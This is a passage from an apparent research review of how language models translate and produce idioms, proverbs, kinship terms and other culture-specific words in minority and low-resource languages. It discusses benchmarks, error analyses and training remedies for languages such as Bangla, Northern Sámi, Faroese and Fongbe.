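*To What Extent Do Large Language Models Understand Bangla Idioms?* (Akter, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) covers one language in much more depth, with a benchmark of 10,822 idioms. Bangla has over 300 million speakers, so it is not a minority language, but Akter and colleagues class it as low-resource. They tested eight models on samples of 1,000 items. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, picked the right meaning for 76% of idioms when one option was correct, and found all the right meanings for 55% when several could be correct. These scores may overstate what the models know, because the wrong options were meanings of other idioms chosen at random, and a model could sometimes eliminate them without knowing the idiom.

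The models also had to rewrite Bangla sentences without changing the meaning of the idiom in them. Three native speakers rated samples of the rewrites from 0 to 2, and their ratings differed sharply from the automatic scores. With five examples in the prompt, Kimi K2 tied for the highest human rating, 1.33, but had the lowest average automatic score of all eight models. Scores based on shared words were the least reliable, since a good paraphrase of an idiom often shares few words with the reference. ROUGE-1, which counts single words in common with the reference, correlated at only 0.15 with the human ratings, compared with 0.80 for the best score based on word vectors.

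Akter and colleagues excluded three Bangla-specific models from their study because the models could not hold a simple conversation. When asked politely who it was, one replied with a story about entering a small shop. Training a model for a particular language does not guarantee that it will handle that language's idioms better than a large general model.

In larger languages, leading models can score almost perfectly on proverb tests. The commercial models in *BRoverbs* (2025) averaged above 95% when matching Portuguese proverbs to short stories. In *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose*, Mensa, Zane and colleagues (2025) used 100 Italian proverbs to test whether models can also tell a proverb from a close imitation. They gave 13 models the beginning of each proverb and four invented endings, plus "none of the other answers", which was always correct. One of the invented endings was a literal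 synonym of the real one. For example, "Actions speak louder than words" would become "Actions speak at higher volume compared to speech".

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models when they had to complete the proverb themselves, when the real ending was among the options, and when it was missing.

| Model | Completes the proverb | Real ending listed | Real ending missing |
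|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 91 | 98 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 99 | 77 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 92 | 64 |
| Grok 3 | 94 | 95 | 26 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88 | 75 | 6 |

Grok 3 could complete 94 of the proverbs, but when the real ending was missing from the options, it detected this for only 26. When models were wrong, they usually chose the literal synonym. The instruction to complete each proverb from the options may have encouraged this, and Mensa and colleagues report no human scores for comparison. The result still matters for writing because changing a proverb's words can produce something no speaker would say, even if the meaning stays the same.

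Mensa and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of two models. Qwen 3's reasoning about the Italian proverbs was always in English, while DeepSeek R1's was in English 44% of the time. In one example, Qwen's reasoning wrongly gave the ending of *Lontano dagli occhi, lontano dal cuore* ("far from the eyes, far from the heart") as "close to the heart". Mensa and colleagues blame this error on the use of English. But the reasoning also included the English equivalent, "Out of sight, out of mind", which should have led to the correct ending. The example is therefore clearer evidence of poor recall than of harm from English.

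### Three ways to translate a proverb

A translator can keep a proverb's image, explain its meaning or replace it with a native proverb. The table shows each approach for translating "The apple doesn't fall far from the tree" into Chinese.

| Rendering | Chinese | English meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 苹果不会掉得离树太远 | The apple won't fall too far from the tree |
| Paraphrase | 孩子长大后会像父母 | A child grows up to be like the parents |
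| Native proverb | 龙生龙,凤生凤,老鼠的儿子会打洞 | Dragons beget dragons, phoenixes beget phoenixes, and a rat's son can dig holes |

The literal version is grammatical, and a reader may guess what it means, but it brings an English image into Chinese. The paraphrase gives the meaning without any trace of English, but it no longer sounds like a proverb. A Chinese speaker might really say the native proverb, but its contrast between dragons and rats could suggest that some families are nobler than others, so it would not suit every conversation about a child who resembles a parent.

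A literal translation of an idiom is sometimes correct. Agarwal, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Rising Tide Lifts All Boats* that "plenty of fish in the sea" has a word-for-word equivalent in Spanish. A study that counted every literal translation as majority-language bias would therefore overestimate the bias. It could also miss bias in a model that paraphrases every proverb, because the model's text would contain no English images, even though it has fewer proverbs than native writers use.

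Wang, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Proverbs Run in Pairs*, turned MAPS into a translation test between English and four other languages, and added proverbs from film and television subtitles. Models translated best between German and English and worst between Bengali and English. Wang and colleagues conclude that models translate proverbs better between culturally similar languages. But German also has far more training text than Bengali and is closer to English in vocabulary and grammar, which could also explain the result. To isolate the effect of culture, a study would need to compare languages with similar amounts of training text, such as two small languages, only one of them spoken in a culture close to that of English speakers.

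Context improved translations of proverbs more than explanations did. For figurative proverbs in subtitles translated from English, GPT-4o mini scored 84.6 on COMET, a program trained to predict how people would rate a translation. Adding an explanation of the proverb raised the score only to 84.8, while adding earlier lines of the dialogue raised it to 85.6. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned what the proverbs meant. Models are less likely to have learned the meanings of proverbs in smaller languages, which the subtitle test did not cover. Wang and colleagues left out even Bengali, because it had only 50 usable subtitle examples in both directions combined.

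Automatic scores are also unreliable for judging translations of proverbs. Wang and colleagues compared two English translations with the reference "Spare the rod and spoil the child". A translation identical to the reference scored 100 on BLEU and 95 on COMET, while "Discipline brings forth filial children" scored 0 and 60. They consider the second translation valid. That judgment is generous, since the translation drops the warning about spoiling the child, but it still conveys much of the meaning and should score higher on BLEU than nonsense would. The Chinese paraphrase about children and parents would also score close to zero if the reference were a native proverb.

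*Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) reports, in its review of research, that language models translate idioms less literally than older translation systems but lag behind dedicated systems when translating into low-resource languages. Users of a small language may therefore have to choose between a system that translates ordinary sentences better and one that translates idioms less literally.

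### Native idioms in generated text

Producing a native idiom is harder than recognising one, because the model must find an expression that speakers really use. *FFE-HALLU* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) tested six models on producing Persian idioms and proverbs. In one task, the model had to supply an idiom or proverb for a given meaning. In another, it had to give a Persian equivalent of an English expression. Native speakers sorted the answers into correct expressions, real expressions with the wrong meaning, and hallucinations (expressions that do not exist in Persian).

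Hosseini and colleagues found that language models frequently made up expressions when translating from English into Persian. A Persian idiom for a person who feels superior to others refers to a special thread spun separately, but one model produced "a mouse in a haystack", which is not a Persian idiom. Most of the models could not reliably tell real idioms from convincing fakes, though GPT-4.1 did relatively well at both finding real idioms and rejecting fake ones.

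Hallucinations in this test include expressions that the model invented and word-for-word translations of English idioms. Only the translations are clear evidence of majority-language bias. An invented expression such as "a mouse in a haystack" may not be based on any other language, so the total number of hallucinations doesn't measure how much English influences a model's Persian.

*WISDOM* (Chafik, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to 39,838 proverbs in 30 languages and regional varieties, including Catalan, Luxembourgish and Kashmiri. Models had to explain a proverb, assign it to one of 20 themes, or supply an established proverb in another language with the same lesson. All seven models struggled with dialects, low-resource languages and proverbs specific to one culture. Assigning themes and supplying equivalent proverbs were especially difficult.

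*WISDOM* itself uses English as a hub, as did the first of the lexical databases that Bella and colleagues compared. Annotators linked each proverb to an English one where they found a clear match, and two proverbs in other languages count as equivalents only if they share an English match. A Kashmiri proverb and a Hindi proverb with the same lesson can't form a pair if English has no proverb for it, so the test of equivalents leaves out some of the proverbs least like English ones. Chafik and colleagues describe the use of English as a practical choice and do not claim that English is neutral.

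All these tests prompt the model for an idiom or proverb. There is very little evidence on how often models use native idioms unprompted. The survey *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025) reports that idioms are less common in text by language models than in human text, but it cites only one study for this, from 2023. That finding is too old and too narrow to support a conclusion about current models in minority languages. The Norwegian proofreaders who checked chatbots' texts recorded word-for-word loans from English but did not count Norwegian idioms.

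A better study would compare how often native writers and models use idioms in texts on the same subjects. Each idiom is rare, so the study would need to count many together. If native writers used each of 200 idioms once per million words, a million words of their text would contain about 200 examples. A model that used them half as often would produce about 100, a difference large enough to detect. A single idiom would appear about once or not at all, which is too rarely to compare. The study would also need to count literal translations of majority-language idioms separately, because a text can contain many idioms, most of them translated from English.

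### Dictionaries of meanings

The simplest remedy is to give the model the idiom's meaning. *Translate Meanings, Not Just Words* (2023) describes IdiomKB, a multilingual database of figurative meanings intended mainly for smaller models. A program looks up the idiom and adds its meaning to the prompt, so the model translates the meaning instead of the separate words. For *estar nas verzas*, the entry would give the meaning "to be distracted", and the model would not translate *verzas* literally as "cabbages".

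Giving a model an idiom's meaning can also improve its writing in the idiom's own language. *Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025) had two models write example sentences for Korean and Turkish idioms that they had earlier failed to understand. The sentences fitted the idioms better when the prompt included the idioms' meanings. This agrees with Gemma's large improvement in low-resource languages when it received the English meaning. It also helps show why explanations did little in the subtitle test, where the models probably knew most of the proverbs already.

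A dictionary can't help with an idiom it doesn't contain, and dictionaries for small languages are likely to have the most gaps. Using a dictionary also tends to produce paraphrases. In *Improving LLM Abilities in Idiomatic Translation*, Donthi, Spencer and colleagues (2025) object that translations based on IdiomKB keep the meaning of the original but lose its style. They tried two ways of finding an equivalent idiom in the target language. One compares vectors that represent the meanings of idioms and picks a close match from a collection, while the other has a language model suggest an equivalent. Human judges found that matching by vectors preserved idiomatic style better.

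This method needs a collection of idioms in the target language, which Donthi and colleagues had to create for Urdu and Hindi. But choosing from a collection instead of relying on a model's suggestions ensures that the expression exists. It may still be wrong for the context, as the Chinese proverb about dragons and rats could be.

### A Spanish–Galician training set

Santamaría Montesinos and colleagues added idioms to a translation system's training data. They selected 66 of about 250 pairs of Spanish and Galician idioms, partly by frequency in collections of text. Even well-known idioms were rare in those collections, so native-speaker linguists added others they considered common.

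The researchers then had a DeepSeek model write 100 Galician sentences for each idiom, and used a second prompt to translate them into Spanish. Writing the Galician first reduces the risk that the sentences will follow Spanish phrasing. A language model can still mix Spanish or Portuguese into its Galician, as ChatGPT did when writing dictionary entries, so the prompt listed common errors and they checked the sentences by hand.

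The researchers trained two small translation systems on about 70 million sentence pairs, adding the idiom sentences to only one system's training data. They compared both with SalamandraTA, a language model for translation that is about 60 times as large. The table gives BLEU scores on idiom sentences and on FLORES, a general translation test.

| Test | Small system without idioms | Small system with idioms | SalamandraTA |
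|---|---|---|---|
| Idiom sentences | 70.4 | 90.2 | 51.9 |
| FLORES | 21.8 | 21.9 | 28.1 |

In a human comparison of the two small systems on idiom sentences, the version trained with idioms translated better in 90.3% of cases and worse in 0.9%. This supports the BLEU result, which alone would be weak evidence of better idiom translation. Adding the idiom sentences did not make general translation worse. In earlier trials, further training an existing system on idioms alone had made it worse, so the researchers retrained the whole system. This took about 40 hours on one graphics processor, which a university or a language organisation could manage.

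The system did not improve on idioms that were missing from the added sentences. The method is therefore good for teaching a system a particular list of idioms, but people who know the language must keep extending the list. The test sentences also came from the same generated collection as the training sentences, so they were probably closer to the training sentences than ordinary Galician would be.

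### Rewards from translation-quality models

Agarwal and colleagues tried to teach models a more general skill. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several translations of an idiom, another program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The scoring programs, including versions of COMET, had learned from human ratings of translations. One version of the reward was

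R = Q(idiom, translation) − Q(literal meaning, translation)

where Q is the program's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how well two texts match in meaning. If a figurative translation scored 0.8 against the idiom and 0.3 against its literal meaning, its reward would be 0.5. A word-for-word translation that scored 0.6 and 0.9 would get −0.3, so training would discourage it.

Researchers trained two small models on 1,000 Chinese or 800 Hindi idioms with English translations. Averaged over five scores, idiom translation improved by about 14 points and the translation of ordinary text by about 8. Training on idioms in one language also improved the translation of idioms in the other. The Galician approach did not improve translation even for new idioms in the same language. Training the models to copy the reference translations, by contrast, made them worse than before training.

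It is less clear that the models learned to understand idioms. Rewards that penalised literal translation worked no better than a reward that measured how well the translation matched the source. Ordinary translation also improved, so part of the gain may reflect better translation in general. Two of the five scores came from the same programs that had supplied the rewards, so the models were trained directly to raise those scores.

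All the tests measured translation into English, so the gains do not show that a model can write better idioms in Hindi, let alone in a minority language. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring program also limits how much a model can learn, and such programs need a lot of parallel data. A program trained on little Breton might give a high score to a literal translation of a French idiom into Breton, and training would then reinforce the literal translation it was meant to correct.

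## Distorted meaning in translation into minority languages

Translation can distort plain statements as well as idioms. The risk is greatest when the target language requires a distinction that the source leaves open, such as whether a brother is older or younger than the speaker, because the translator has to add information. Linguists call this kind of mismatch, where one language has a word for a notion and another has no equivalent, lexical untranslatability. Translations into small languages also contain invented words, wrong endings and other errors unrelated to English, and most published scores do not separate these from errors caused by the influence of a majority language.

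### Elder and younger brothers

In *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons*, Khishigsuren, Bella and colleagues (2022) describe translating "My brother is three years younger than me" into five languages with Google Translate on 20 December 2021.

| Language | Word for "brother" | Meaning of the translation |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | брат | My brother is three years younger than me |
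| Hungarian | bátyám | My elder brother is three years younger than me |
| Japanese | 兄 | My elder brother is three years younger than me |
| Mongolian | ах | My elder brother is three years younger than me |
| Korean | 형 | The same, and the speaker must be male |

Of the five languages, only Russian has an everyday word for a brother of any age. Hungarian also has a term for this, *fiútestvér*, but Bella and colleagues note that it is fairly rare, so a system that relies on word frequencies uses the common word for an elder brother.

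A human translator would see "younger" and choose the right word. "My brother lives in Budapest" doesn't indicate whether he is older or younger, so the safest choice in Hungarian is the broader word *testvér* ("sibling"), which omits the brother's sex but adds nothing false. Mongolian has no word for "sibling", and "relative" would sound odd, so a translator without further context has to guess or offer both versions.

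*Lexical Diversity in Kinship Across Languages and Dialects* (2023) reports that Google Translate turned "my sister is ten years older than me" into a Javanese sentence meaning "my younger sibling is ten years older than me". The correct word would have been *mbakyu*, which means "elder sister".

Missing equivalents explain only some of the errors. Khishigsuren and colleagues published two averages for the kinship test that produced the bias score of 0.49: the distance from the right meaning across all 50 sentences, and the same distance across only the sentences whose term has no equivalent in the target language. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures, assuming that each missing equivalent belongs to a different sentence.

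| Language | Terms without an equivalent | Average distance, no equivalent | Average distance, other sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 6 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Japanese | 13 | 1.06 | 0.14 |
| Korean | 12 | 1.58 | 0.69 |
| Hungarian | 19 | 1.31 | 0.91 |
| Mongolian | 12 | 1.33 | 1.05 |

In Japanese, the translator rarely made mistakes when an equivalent existed, so most of its errors came from the mismatch with English. In Mongolian, it did almost as badly on sentences with an equivalent as on those without one, which suggests that much of the problem was that the translator was generally weak in Mongolian.

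Northern Sámi has more words for uncles than English or Finnish. A father's elder brother is *eahki*, a father's younger brother is *čeahci* and a mother's brother is *eanu*. Finnish distinguishes a father's brother (*setä*) from a mother's brother (*eno*) but does not mark relative age. A translator working from Finnish has less to guess than one working from English, but must still choose between *eahki* and *čeahci* for *setä*.

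Such errors can also affect what a system does with the translation. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* describes a 2024 experiment by Ebrahimi and von der Wense with questions that contain words of this kind. Systems gave worse answers to machine translations of the questions into Catalan, Hindi and three other languages than to ideal translations.

### Raw and cooked rice

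Like Korean, Swahili has separate words for uncooked rice (*mchele*) and cooked rice (*wali*), and it has no general word for both. A system that translates "This rice is tasty" as *Mchele huu ni kitamu* uses the word for uncooked rice, although "tasty" suggests that the rice is cooked. In "I bought two kilos of rice", *mchele* would normally be right. A system that always wrote *mchele* would therefore do well on a test made of shopping sentences and badly on one about meals.

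Researchers call this choice lexical selection. *Using Language Models to Disambiguate Lexical Choices in Translation* (2024) defines it as picking the most appropriate target word for a source word in its context. The right word is harder to pick in the rice sentence than in the one about the brother, which states the relative age outright. For the rice sentence, the translator has to know that people usually call rice tasty after it is cooked.

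Translating from Swahili into English is easier. *Wali* (cooked rice) and *mchele* (raw rice) can both become "rice", which is less precise but still true. The lost distinction does harm if the English is then translated into a language that needs it, such as Japanese, which also has separate words for raw and cooked rice. A direct translation from Swahili could keep the distinction, but a system that goes through English has only "rice" to work with and may turn a cooked dish into raw grain.

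### A cousin who changes sex

A language that connects two others in this way is a pivot language. In Bella and colleagues' example, a French sentence meaning "my cousin married a tall man" was translated into Italian with English as the pivot. The feminine *cousine* became "cousin" and then the masculine *cugino* instead of *cugina*.

The second translation could recover the person's sex only from other clues. The sentence contains one, since most people who marry a man are women, but the system did not use it. *ConGA* (2026) shows that this part of the problem persists in language models. When the English text did not specify a person's gender, both models it tested chose masculine forms far more often than feminine ones.

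Developers use English as a pivot because it saves work and because few translated sentences exist for most language pairs without English. The 24 official languages of the European Union form 276 pairs, but a developer who pivots through English needs models for only 23 of them. For a small language, pivoting may be the only practical way to translate into most other languages.

Language models can translate directly, without first writing out an English version, but a pivot language can still influence them. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models could work out the grammar of a language disguised by a cipher. Adding text in a known language helped when the two grammars agreed and hurt when they differed. When given text in Japanese, which puts the verb last, Gemma 4 wrongly classified 74% of non-verb-final languages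 as verb-final, compared with 15% without the Japanese text.

English appeared to work better as the pivot, but it has the same grammatical value as the hidden language in 62% of the test items, so a model could often be right by copying English. The test measured grammatical analysis, not translation, but it suggests that a model with little knowledge of a language may interpret it through whichever language accompanies it.

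### Kinship terms in newer models

According to Bella and colleagues, translation tools had begun by early 2024 to offer correct versions of the brother sentence, but only as second or third alternatives. No retest of the rice or cousin sentences on the leading systems of 2026 appears to have been published. The closest recent evidence comes from *Recognized but Not Produced*, in which Pardasani and Singh (2026) asked five open-weight models to write birthday greetings and wedding invitations in Hindi, Tamil and Korean. The English prompts stated the relationship in full, for example "father's elder brother".

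GLM-5.1 used an accepted kinship term in 72% of its messages, Kimi-K2.6 in 49%, Sarvam-M in 40%, GPT-OSS-120B in 35% and Llama 3.3 in 24%. GPT-OSS-120B picked the right term in 91% of cases when it was given four options, compared with 36% when it had to write the same terms itself. The wrong options were easy to rule out, so the gap doesn't prove that the model had learned the terms well.

Some errors resemble the one with the Hungarian brother. GPT-OSS-120B used the Hindi word for a father's mother when the prompt asked for a mother's mother, but always got the father's mother right. Across the five models, accuracy in Hindi was 43 percentage points higher for relatives on the father's side than for the matching relatives on the mother's side, compared with a difference of only 4 points in Korean. The prompts did not rely on the English word "grandmother", which covers both sides, so English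 alone can't explain the Hindi result. The models may have replaced a rarer Hindi term with a more common one.

Other messages were not written in the requested script, a failure unrelated to family relations. Llama 3.3 wrote none of its 162 Korean messages in Korean script. Of all 1,290 failed messages, 20% contained no character of the requested script, and 52% contained the wrong kinship term from the researchers' list. Those wrong terms could reflect English categories.

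Pardasani and Singh checked only whether an accepted term appeared somewhere in the message, and no human judged the results. The models were also writing rather than translating, and none of the three languages is small. The study shows that some open models of 2026 still confuse relatives that English groups under one word, but it does not show how often the leading commercial models do.

### Why direction matters

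Translating into a small language is usually harder than translating out of it. A rule of probability helps to explain why. For a source sentence x and a possible translation y,

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) × p(y)

The first factor on the right measures how well y accounts for the source sentence, and the second measures how likely y is as a sentence of the target language. Language models don't calculate the two separately, but good translation requires both kinds of knowledge. A model can learn what ordinary Finnish looks like from a vast amount of text, but it has very little text to learn from in Northern Sámi.

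A model also needs to know less of a language to read it than to write it. If it recognises most of the words in a Sámi sentence, it can often guess the rest and write fluent Finnish. To write the Sámi sentence, it must produce every word with the right ending. The vocabulary test ChiKhaPo likewise found that models translate into English better than out of it.

Translation is also difficult when one language makes a distinction that the other doesn't. The Sámi words *eahki* (father's older brother) and *čeahci* (father's younger brother) both correctly become *setä* in Finnish, but someone translating *setä* into Sámi can't tell which to use. In other cases, the smaller language can be the one with fewer words. Training on more Sámi text would improve a model's word endings, but it can't supply the uncle's relative age when the source sentence omits it.

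### Northern Sámi and Finnish

*How multilingual are multilingual LLMs?* (Sälevä and Lignos, 2026) measured translation in both directions between Finnish, which has about 6 million speakers, and Northern Sámi, an Indigenous language of Norway, Sweden and Finland with about 25,000. The two languages are related and both build long words from many endings, so differences in structure affect the comparison less than they would affect one with English.

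The researchers first tested models from five families without additional training. Google's translation model MADLAD-400 performed best, and it was the only family that explicitly supports both Sámi and Finnish. On 2,000 general sentences, its 10-billion-parameter version scored 9.0 BLEU into Sámi and 24.2 into Finnish. Aya 101 scored between 2 and 3 in both directions, and Aya Expanse and Ministral 3 scored below 1.

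Gemma 3 scored zero when it always chose the most probable next token. When it sampled tokens according to their probabilities, it scored 4.5 for translation into Sámi and 10.0 for translation into Finnish. A single setting can therefore make a model appear to have no knowledge of a language when it has some.

Sälevä and Lignos then fine-tuned MADLAD-400. The table gives BLEU scores on the general test. The scores without fine-tuning are slightly higher than those above because the models compared several candidate translations before choosing one.

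| Fine-tuning data | 3B, into Sámi | 3B, into Finnish | 10B, into Sámi | 10B, into Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.22 | 21.00 | 10.75 | 25.68 |
| 25,106 sentence pairs | 23.22 | 36.15 | 28.28 | 42.00 |
| The same pairs in both directions | 24.19 | 35.64 | 29.37 | 41.97 |
| The pairs plus 462,756 synthetic ones | 6.20 | 21.07 | 22.44 | 19.03 |

A collection of 25,106 pairs is very small for machine translation, but it raised the larger model's score into Sámi by a factor of 2.6 and its score into Finnish by a factor of 1.6. The Finnish score was the highest published at the time, well above the previous best of 28.21. The gap between the two directions narrowed only slightly, from 14.9 points to 13.7.

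The gains were smaller on 151 news sentences, where the larger model's score rose from 9.59 to 14.88 for translation into Sámi and from 17.64 to 23.08 for translation into Finnish. The news scores are probably a better guide to how the model would handle unfamiliar text, because the training pairs came from the same source as the general test.

The synthetic pairs combined Sámi sentences by human writers with Finnish translations by an older, rule-based program. With these pairs added, the larger model translated into Sámi better than it did without fine-tuning, but worse than with the 25,106 pairs alone. It translated into Finnish worse than it did without fine-tuning. A plausible reason is that the model learned to write Sámi from human text but Finnish from machine output. This doesn't explain why the smaller model's scores barely changed in either direction. Sälevä and Lignos also trained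 on the larger collection for one pass instead of three, so the comparison isn't exact.

Fine-tuning helped Gemma 3 less, with its 12-billion-parameter version reaching 12.49 into Sámi and 14.66 into Finnish. Google built TranslateGemma for translation and trained it on both languages, but without fine-tuning, its largest version scored only 4.47 into Sámi and 8.61 into Finnish. Including a language in a model's training data evidently does not guarantee usable translations.

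Scores near zero indicate failure, because the output shares almost nothing with a correct translation. A score of 28 is harder to interpret. Sälevä and Lignos, who do not speak Northern Sámi, acknowledge that they can't tell how much the models would help its speakers. BLEU also doesn't measure whose norms the output follows, since the wrong word for an uncle lowers the score like any other mismatch. If the reference translation followed Finnish phrasing, a model would score higher by doing the same.

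### English into Faroese

Native speakers examined translations into Faroese, the official language of the Faroe Islands. In *Rethinking Low-Resource MT*, Scalvini, Debess and colleagues (2025) compared large language models with NLLB, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. They fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB on about 100,000 short English–Faroese sentence pairs and 70,000 synthetic ones.

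Two Faroese linguists then assessed translations of about 200 recent English sentences by four systems. They marked each error as minor or major and gave every translation an overall score from 0 to 100. The errors also produced a second score:

error score = −(minor errors) − 4.8 × (major errors)

A translation with two minor errors and one major error would get −6.8. The table combines the linguists' averages with automatic scores from FLORES, a general test.

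| System | BLEU | chrF | Overall human score | Error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.6 | 55.3 | 87.7 | −2.3 |
| NLLB, fine-tuned | 21.2 | 53.5 | 84.8 | −2.3 |
| GPT-SW3, fine-tuned | 18.3 | 50.3 | 78.8 | −4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 17.5 | 49.5 | 75.3 | −6.3 |

The small NLLB model came close to Claude and had higher automatic scores than GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-SW3, a model for the Nordic languages, beat the slightly larger Llama, which suggests that knowledge of related languages helped. All these systems are from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. But it shows that a community can get good results from a model small enough to run on ordinary hardware.

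Synthetic data helped here, raising a smaller NLLB model with 600 million parameters from 17.1 to 20.0 BLEU. GPT-SW3 created the training pairs by translating Faroese sentences into English, so NLLB learned to write Faroese from original Faroese text. The Sámi experiment also used original Sámi text to train translation into Sámi, but the benefit was smaller, so human-written text in the target language is not enough by itself.

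The linguists described several recurring errors. Some were purely grammatical, such as wrong endings, especially on adjectives. The systems also invented compounds that follow the rules of Faroese word formation but that nobody uses, such as *telduheimsniðgóðskapur* for "artificial intelligence". These are harder to classify, because a model may produce them by copying the parts of an English term or because it hasn't learned the Faroese one. All the systems tended to translate word for word, even idioms and fixed phrases, which is the clearest sign of English influence.

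In *What's Wrong With This Translation?*, Debess, Karakanta and Scalvini (2025) built a more detailed error classification with separate categories for foreign words from English, Icelandic and the mainland Scandinavian languages, so it can record interference from a neighbouring language separately from English influence. They used it to find which errors lowered an expert's quality ratings most, not to compare how much each language interfered. In Claude's translations, these were wrong adjective endings, followed by wrong terms. Foreign words were less frequent but also lowered the ratings.

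For a small GPT-SW3 model, missing or incomplete content was the main problem. A weak system may therefore show little majority-language influence because it fails to convey the sentence at all. As such failures become rarer in better models, unnatural wording and borrowed words are likely to make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

Nineteen other Faroese speakers ranked the three systems in the same order as the expert, but saw a larger difference between the best two. On a scale from 0 to 5, they gave Claude 4.35 and NLLB 3.56, while the expert gave 4.40 and 4.28. Each translation was rated by only one of these speakers, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

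### Hausa and Fongbe

The same models can perform very differently on two languages that both have little digital text. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) tested translation from English into Hausa, which has 58 million speakers, and Fongbe, which has 2.3 million. The table shows BLEU scores on 10,000 sentences and the average overall rating, from 1 to 5, that three speakers of each language gave to 50 translations.

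| Model | Hausa BLEU | Hausa rating | Fongbe BLEU | Fongbe rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 14.50 | 4.46 | 1.29 | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.91 | 4.19 | 2.51 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.52 | 3.37 | 4.66 | 2.20 |

Even the best system's Fongbe translations would need complete rewriting. The Hausa translations are good enough that they could contain less visible errors, such as English-like phrasing or wrong distinctions, but the study did not count these. Raters scored cultural appropriateness separately, but those scores closely followed the scores for fluency and meaning.

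Fongbe speakers can express "he cut the meat with a knife" through a chain of verbs, roughly "he took knife cut meat". A future study could test whether a model that writes correct Fongbe uses such chains as often as native writers do, or stays closer to the English structure.

The study also gives reason to distrust automatic scores. Raters preferred GPT-4o Mini's Hausa translations, but every automatic measure ranked Claude first. For Fongbe, the learned score COMET ranked the small open model Qwen2.5-7B highest, although that model had the lowest BLEU score. Adjovi and colleagues examined XLM-RoBERTa, the language model on which COMET depends, and found that it gave different texts in the same language almost identical representations, with an average similarity above 0.99 in both Hausa and Fongbe (1 means no difference). A score built on such representations can hardly distinguish a good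 translation from a bad one, and is even less able to detect a single wrong word, such as the wrong term for an uncle.

Some of the Fongbe reference translations were faulty. One was in Chinese, another consisted of corrupted characters, and about a third of a checked sample was religious text. The human ratings are more trustworthy, but Fongbe speakers rarely learn to write the language at school, and the recruited raters rated their own reading ability 3 out of 5.

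### Token activation rate

Researchers often can't find out how much of a language a model saw in training. In *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026), the proposed substitute is the token activation rate, the share of a model's vocabulary that appears in a sample of text in the language:

TAR = (different tokens in the sample) / (tokens in the vocabulary)

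A sample of 3,000 Arabic sentences contained 2,469 of the 151,669 tokens in Qwen3-4B's vocabulary, a rate of 1.63%.

Qian and Scherrer tested 15 models on 22 translation directions. For each direction, they added the rates of the two languages and compared the sum with the COMET score. The correlation was between 0.47 and 0.72 for all but one model. Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew had notably low rates in nearly every model, and translations involving them were among the worst.

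Many models also scored lower when the languages' grammars were further apart. This drop may be smaller for larger models. Sayeedi, Alam and colleagues (2025), in *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?*, found that the gap in COMET scores between closely related and other language pairs was 0.105 for small open models and 0.049 for large ones.

Translation directions without English also scored lower on average than those with it. This is consistent with models depending on English, but some of the difference may come from the test sentences, which were not the same for the two groups. Those for the pairs without English included talks and Swiss government texts.

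Models that reason in writing before translating tended to reason at greater length when the target language had a low rate. This is consistent with the asymmetry of direction, since translation was harder when the models had to write in the poorly represented language. The extra reasoning did not reliably help. Across language pairs, longer reasoning was associated with larger gains in quality for Qwen3-4B but with smaller gains or with losses for DeepSeek-V3.2.

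To check that the rate reflects training data, Qian and Scherrer used two models with published language shares. Languages with more training text generally had higher rates, but the relationship was loose. In EuroLLM-22B, English made up 82.5% of the training data and had a rate of 6.5%, while Italian made up 6% and had a rate of 7.3%.

The rate may be least reliable for minority languages written in the Latin alphabet. Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew have their own scripts, so few tokens learned from other languages appear in their text. A Northern Sámi sample would contain many word fragments that the tokeniser learned from English or Finnish, and each would count towards the rate even if the model had seen almost no Sámi. The rate also depends only on which tokens occur, not on what they mean, so *mchele* would contribute the same tokens whether the rice was raw or cooked.

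## Remedies in data, training and use

Majority-language bias has several causes, and a remedy for one can leave the others in place. For example, collecting more text does not reduce the share that is machine-translated. Developers can change the mix of training text, train a finished model further or generate extra examples. Users can add information to the prompt.

### Broader training mixes

Training on more text in more languages directly addresses the shortage of data for minority languages. *Apertus* is a useful example because its developers publish their data. They took text in 1,811 languages from FineWeb-2, a collection of web pages, and kept the languages in their natural proportions instead of using a sampling exponent to increase the share of those with less text.

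For 20 large languages, the developers started with only the third of documents that a quality filter rated highest. To preserve the proportions between languages, they took a random third of the documents in every other language, so even languages with hardly any text lost two-thirds of their documents. They did not apply the quality filter to these smaller languages, so a machine-translated page was as likely to be kept as a good one.

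On INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge in 44 languages, the larger Apertus model scored 57.0%, the best result among models with public training data. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, which are about the same size but focus on far fewer languages, scored 64.1% and 69.7%. Apertus beat both on XCOPA, a multilingual test of everyday reasoning. The models also differ in other ways, so these scores don't isolate the effect of training on many languages, but that training alone did not put Apertus ahead on INCLUDE. Neither test measures whose norms a model follows when it writes.

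The mix has since become narrower. In *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), multilingual web pages and PDF documents make up 28.6% of the text used for continued training in the first two stages and 18.0% in the third, while code and mathematics grow from 15% to 41%. The developers now filter 100 languages for quality instead of 20, which should help medium-sized languages. For the remaining languages, they keep a random tenth of the documents.

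### Continued training from a related language

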